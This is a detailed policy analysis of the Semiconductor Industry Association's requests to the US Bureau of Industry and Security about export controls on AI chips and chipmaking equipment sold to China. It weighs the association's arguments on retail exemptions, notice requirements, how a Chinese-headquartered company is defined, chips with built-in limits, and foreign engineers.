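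Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich argue in a CSIS report, *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, that toolmakers from third countries have used the US controls to win Chinese customers. This gives SIA stronger support, but Applied Materials helped fund the report, so it isn't independent of the companies that SIA was defending.

ASML's sales do support SIA's other claim, that a control fails if China can buy elsewhere. *The Lithography Loophole*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank AEI, found that China accounted for 70% of ASML's 2024 sales of immersion machines, the most capable kind it is allowed to sell there. Chinese factories can use these machines to make small numbers of near-frontier chips without extreme ultraviolet machines, which the Netherlands does not let ASML sell to China.

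### How far Chinese toolmakers have come

SIA warned that the controls were also helping Chinese toolmakers. Its main evidence was a market analysis, reported by Reuters, which found that they had won 47.25% of equipment tenders from Chinese foundries between January and August 2023. That figure weights all tenders equally, so one for a cleaning machine counts as much as one for a lithography machine costing many times more. It also covers only foundries, which make chips for other companies, and excludes purchases made without a tender.

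The House committee's estimate for the same year is far lower. It put Chinese toolmakers at 14% of their home market and 3.2% of the world market in 2023, up from 6% and 1.3% in 2020. They were growing quickly from a small base, mainly outside lithography, and most of that period came before the October 2022 rule. China set targets in 2015 for making its own lithography machines, but it had not produced a commercially viable immersion machine when the committee reported ten years later.

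According to SIA, American firms could no longer service machines already in Chinese factories, so makers of older chips were replacing those machines with Chinese ones. The equipment rule should have limited this problem, because it lets US persons service even newly listed machines in a factory that makes no advanced chips. But an American equipment supplier that doesn't know whether a Chinese factory makes advanced chips has to get a licence, so a maker of older chips may still prefer a local supplier that doesn't ask what its factory makes.

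The committee doubted that further limits would speed up China's effort much. Beijing's main chip investment fund has raised an estimated $100 billion over three rounds, and the committee thought Chinese toolmakers might already be receiving as much capital as they could use. If so, SIA's warning applies mostly to whether Chinese factories will buy domestic tools. Subsidies can pay for developing a Chinese machine, but a factory has little reason to try it while it can still buy a better one from Lam.

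### Acting first

In the chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it "shares concerns" about unilateral controls that put American companies at a competitive disadvantage, but it thought delay was worse. It argued that if the October 2022 rule had taken effect six months later, Chinese buyers would have had time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts. BIS made this argument in response to a request for a later start date, but it applies even more to waiting for allies. The usual forum for shared controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus and includes Russia, so waiting for agreement there might have delayed the controls indefinitely.

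Acting first can also persuade allies to follow. Japan's new controls came nine months after the first American ones. In the equipment rule, BIS then claimed authority over one class of immersion lithography machine if it contained any American parts, unless the exporting country had put such machines on its own control list. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring Dutch licenses for two ASML models in this class. This pressure got another government to control the same item, as SIA had asked in the first of its five requests, but it did not produce matching end-use controls.

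On 2 December 2024, BIS issued new "foreign direct product" rules to bring more chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology under US licensing (Holland & Knight, 2024). It exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands. Of the competitors SIA had listed, those in South Korea, Taiwan and Israel therefore lost some of their advantage, while Tokyo Electron and ASML kept theirs. China retaliated against the United States, which had acted first, by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to it.

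The House committee wants the US government to press the Dutch and Japanese governments to match US controls and, if they refuse, to apply the foreign direct product rules to their companies. It argues that this would be legally simple because every foreign chipmaking machine contains chips made with American technology. Foreign toolmakers would then face the same restrictions as their American competitors, as the American companies asked, but through rules that SIA dislikes. SIA warned in 2023 that such rules encourage companies to design American technology out of their products, which makes the rules less effective over time. If the committee is right about the chips, this would probably take very long for chipmaking machines, since their makers would have to find chips made without American tools or software.

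Some members of Congress have since proposed replacing the distinction between factories with a ban on selling China any chipmaking tool that it can't make itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. lawmakers demand sales ban on chipmaking tools to China*. A country-wide ban would be easier for allies to copy than the end-use controls, because nobody would need to know what a particular factory makes. It would also end American sales to many factories that the October 2023 rules had let American companies supply. In June 2026, AEI described China's access to immersion machines as a loophole that the United States and its allies had yet to close.

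## What SIA asked BIS to change in the chip rule

In its chip letter, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) also asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to change particular clauses of the chip rule. Some changes would only have made the rule easier to follow, while others would have allowed sales that BIS meant to stop.

### Which chips to control

BIS had asked commenters how it could limit the control to chips that matter for training large AI systems. SIA proposed no new thresholds and suggested that BIS's technical advisory committees discuss the matter. But it made two requests that would have loosened the control on some chips.

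SIA asked BIS to exempt any chip that retailers sell from stock to the public without restriction and that buyers can install without much help. It took this test from an existing exemption for mass-market software and argued that BIS can't effectively control goods sold this way. It also asked BIS to open License Exception NAC to every data-centre chip with a TPP below 4,800. NAC lets an exporter notify BIS instead of applying for a licence, but the chip rule excluded data-centre chips with a density of 5.92 or more.

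The table shows how both requests would have affected sales of three Nvidia chips to China. The L4 is a small data-centre card and the RTX 4090 is a gaming card. Their TPP figures use half of Nvidia's top advertised speeds, which assume that many of the values in the data are zero.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Chip rule | With SIA's change to NAC | With the retail exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
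| L4 | 1,940 | 6.6 | Licence, presumption of denial | Notice to BIS | Exempt only if sold at retail |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | Notice to BIS | No change | Exempt |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Licence, presumption of denial | No change | Exempt only if sold at retail |

The change to NAC would have helped the L4 but not the A800, whose TPP is too high. SIA argued that BIS already treated chips with a TPP below 4,800 as less powerful, since it exempted them if they were not for data centres. SIA wrote that there was no apparent security reason or "other logical reason" for performance density to matter below that level.

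But BIS had explained in the rule that it set a density limit because buyers could otherwise match a restricted chip by combining smaller ones. Three L4s have a combined TPP of about 5,800, more than an A100. BIS's exemption for chips with a TPP below 4,800 is consistent with this reason, because it covers only chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

SIA could have made the better argument that the L4 exchanges data with other chips at about a tenth of the A100's speed, so a group of L4s is much worse at training a large model than their combined TPP suggests. BIS's formula can't account for this because BIS dropped the bandwidth test. The request was also fairly modest, since BIS could still have objected to any sale after receiving notice.

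The retail exemption would have gone further because it had no performance limit. A company could have exempted a powerful chip from the controls by selling it in shops. The comparison with software is also weak, because every chip has to be made and shipped, whereas anyone can copy a program for free. Controls can therefore obstruct a buyer who needs ten thousand gaming cards even if they fail to stop a traveller carrying two.

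Both the exemption for less powerful chips and access to NAC depend on whether a chip is for data centres, a term BIS had not defined. SIA proposed defining a data centre as "a facility that provides shared access to applications and data" using complex computing, network and storage infrastructure. It wanted to separate the places where developers train models from the many smaller sites that only run them. But its definition set no minimum size, so a company server room could meet it. In April 2024 SIA added that the facility should exceed some level of computing power.

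### Notice or licence

Exporters file NAC notices through BIS's online system, and one notice covers all later shipments under the same purchase order. If no agency objects during the 25-day review, the exporter gets a confirmation number to enter in the export declaration. BIS expected about 3,000 notices a year but only 200 additional licence applications.

SIA called NAC "effectively a new license requirement". It was right that exporters now had to wait for an answer before shipping chips that had mostly needed no permission. But exporters can ship under NAC unless someone objects, whereas a licence application for a restricted chip starts from a presumption of denial.

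SIA's complaint about procedure was stronger. BIS had created the exception before settling how the agencies would review notices or resolve disagreements, and exporters had no way to appeal. SIA asked for published deadlines and a dispute process like the one for licences. The government was also slow to set up the paperwork. On 22 March 2024, four months after the rule took effect, *New BIS License Types C67 and C68* (2024) announced the codes for declaring NAC shipments.

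BIS had already answered one of SIA's questions by saying that exporters need a purchase order, except for commercial samples. Exporters also have to state a quantity in the notice, but customers often test a few samples before deciding how many chips to buy. SIA asked whether exporters should estimate six months of shipments or two years.

SIA also proposed that BIS review each product and customer once and then, where appropriate, accept annual reports, much as it does for encryption products. Exporters would get bulk authorisations and report shipments afterwards. This would save work for exporters and BIS, but BIS would learn of a suspicious order only after the chips had left. BIS had told exporters that it considers quantity, yet a customer that passed review as a buyer of fifty chips could later order fifty thousand.

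### Who counts as a Chinese company

The chip rule's licence requirement applies to Chinese-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries abroad, so exporters have to know where a customer is headquartered. BIS asked for comments on how to define a company's headquarters.

SIA said the test should be where a company is legally organised, which an exporter can look up, rather than where it is headquartered. If BIS kept the headquarters test, SIA asked whether an exporter would need a certificate from every customer or could rely on the customer's website, whether it would have to check again in case the headquarters moved, and whether BIS would penalise honest mistakes.

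SIA's definition would miss many Chinese companies because they are incorporated outside China. Suppose Tencent, the Chinese internet company, sets up a subsidiary in Malaysia to run a data centre. The subsidiary would be Malaysian, and Tencent's listed parent is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, although its managers work in Shenzhen. Under SIA's definition neither company would count as Chinese, and the subsidiary could buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence. BIS had introduced the licence requirement to stop Chinese companies from training AI models in data centres abroad, so accepting SIA's definition would have defeated that purpose.

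BIS could have helped exporters without creating this gap by telling them which checks were sufficient, as SIA also requested. Chip factories also had to recognise when a chip they were making for a Chinese customer was under US control. BIS had told them to treat a design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. SIA found this helpful, but it preferred lists where possible and wanted a list of companies that exporters could load into their screening software. A list is easier to use, but it can't include a newly created front company.

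In 2026, exporters asked BIS whether the headquarters requirement still applied. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce certain other requirements, according to *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that exporters still needed a licence to sell to a Chinese-headquartered company or its subsidiaries abroad, and had needed one since November 2023.

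By then Chinese companies may have bought many chips this way. Quartz (2026) reported concern that the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without licences. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) cited a claim that the total was in the hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. It also quoted the analyst Chris McGuire, who blamed BIS for not enforcing its own controls. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) said that data centres that had received unlicensed chips could keep using them until further notice.

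The confusion was about whether BIS still required a licence, so a different definition of headquarters wouldn't have settled it. SIA could still cite the confusion as proof that exporters need clear rules.

The headquarters test also leaves a way around the control, because a Chinese company can rent time on someone else's chips instead of buying its own, for example in an American-owned data centre in Malaysia. The first of BIS's seven questions asked what rules cloud providers should follow when customers use their computers to develop powerful AI models. SIA said it would not comment on that question or on the seventh, which asked whether ordinary commercial data centres were starting to meet the definition of a supercomputer. It gave no reason, though its members mostly make chips rather than rent them out.

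### Limits built into the chip

BIS had also asked whether it could exempt a chip from the controls if the chip's hardware prevented its use in a very large cluster. In BIS's example, up to 256 AI chips could work together at full speed but could send or receive data outside their group at no more than one gigabyte per second. Each chip would use cryptographic keys, held in tamper-proof hardware, to identify the others in its group. A buyer could train small or medium-sized models but not the largest ones.

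Such a chip would have allowed the narrower control SIA wanted, but SIA warned against the idea. It said buyers would avoid American chips because they would worry about privacy and suspect that the US government could monitor them. It also thought it very unlikely that anyone could track semiconductors this way, because the industry ships over a trillion a year.

SIA's point about tracking doesn't apply to BIS's example, which limited connections between chips and didn't require anyone to know where the chips were. The trillion chips also include the cheap ones in toasters and cars, and AI chips are a tiny fraction of the total.

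SIA's concern about buyers was more serious. Nvidia's trouble selling the H20 in 2025 suggests that suspicion about a chip's security can reduce sales, although Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a different mechanism, one that verifies the location of advanced chips after export. SIA opposed the bill in March 2026. SIA's privacy objection applies better to this proposal than to BIS's, because checking a chip's location involves monitoring it. That monitoring could also help BIS find chips smuggled into China, which a limit on connections could not do.

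### Foreign engineers

When an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee, US law can treat this as an export to the employee's home country, even if the employee is in California. BIS had excluded these "deemed exports" from the chip rule's new licence requirements, but it asked what would happen if it included them.

SIA urged BIS to keep the exclusion. A change would affect nationals of 45 countries, and SIA said even a presumption of approval would discourage companies from hiring them, because new employees would have to wait for a licence before starting work. It expected the US chip industry to be short of 67,000 technicians, computer scientists and engineers by 2030. About 17,000 of the missing workers would be engineers with a master's degree or doctorate, and SIA argued that American graduates alone could not fill those jobs for the foreseeable future. It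 added that foreign competitors face no equivalent rule.

SIA also asked BIS to widen the exclusion. An engineer designing an AI chip may need technology listed under older control list entries for microprocessors and other computers, which still required a licence. According to SIA, BIS sometimes granted these licences with conditions so strict that the employee could not do the job. In the chip rule, BIS had already accepted part of this argument by amending two overlapping entries to protect the exclusion.

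The argument against widening it is that an engineer can take knowledge home, where BIS can't recover it. BIS had asked companies how they protect their technology from this risk, but SIA described no safeguards in its answer. BIS therefore had good evidence about the burden of requiring licences but very little about the risk it had asked about.

### Complexity and late consultation

SIA said the rules were so complex that companies with similar products could reasonably interpret them differently. In its example, an American company sells chip-design software to a firm in a third country, knowing that the firm will use it to create designs for an advanced factory in China. It is unclear whether the American company needs a licence, because the software never goes to China and the finished designs are outside US jurisdiction.

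SIA drafted two opposite answers and asked BIS to choose one. Under the first, the company needs a licence because it knows its software will ultimately help to make advanced chips in China. Under the second, it doesn't need one because neither the software nor anything containing it will reach the factory. A company that cautiously followed the first answer would lose the sale to a competitor that followed the second.

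BIS had rejected an earlier claim that only a handful of experts could understand its rules, but it conceded that focused controls can be more complex than broad ones. This is a problem for SIA, which wanted the controls to be both narrower and simpler, because a rule that is very easy to follow, such as a ban on all AI chips, can also be very broad.

SIA also asked BIS to publish proposed rules when possible and to consult industry regularly. BIS had answered similar requests by saying that advance warning lets Chinese buyers stockpile. It said the rules it had proposed in the past often concerned goods already under State Department controls, so those rules were less urgent.

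That is a good reason not to announce a new restriction in advance, but a much weaker one for not consulting on what "headquartered" means or how NAC should work. BIS could have kept the licence requirements in force while it proposed definitions and took comments on them.

### The April 2024 corrections

BIS amended both October rules on 4 April 2024. It presented the new rule as a clarification in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024), but the law firm Akin Gump described some of the changes as substantive in *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* (2024).

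One change in the corrections rule split the NAC exception in two (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). The bureau kept the name NAC for sales that require notice and created a second exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, for sales to countries that are on its lists but not under an arms embargo. Exporters had not needed to give notice for those countries before either, so the change made the exception clearer without exempting more chips from licensing.

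The split also went against SIA's request that BIS confirm exporters need not give notice of a sale to a Chinese-headquartered company if the chips' final destination is outside China. BIS instead wrote that NAC, which requires notice, covers such companies "wherever located".

The Semiconductor Industry Association replied on 29 April with a list of earlier comments that it said BIS had not yet addressed. It asked again for a definition of headquarters, the retail exemption, a formal review and appeals process for NAC, and bulk authorisations. It also repeated its request to keep and widen the exclusion for foreign employees.

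SIA wanted companies to be able to move a chip within a country for repair or storage without a new authorisation. BIS had already addressed this in October 2023, when it told an earlier commenter that a repair shop uses an item for a different purpose from its owner, so moving the item there counts as a change of end use. SIA replied that past practice didn't support this reading and asked BIS for examples.

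SIA also had a new complaint about BIS's comments on evasion in the corrections rule. It read them as suggesting that a toolmaker might still need a licence if it rearranged its supply chain to avoid the requirement. SIA said BIS had historically applied the ban on evasion to deceptive or otherwise illegitimate conduct, and that companies should be free to reorganise openly and in good faith. It asked BIS to withdraw the comments or, if it wanted a broader ban, to propose a definition of evasion, with examples, for public comment.
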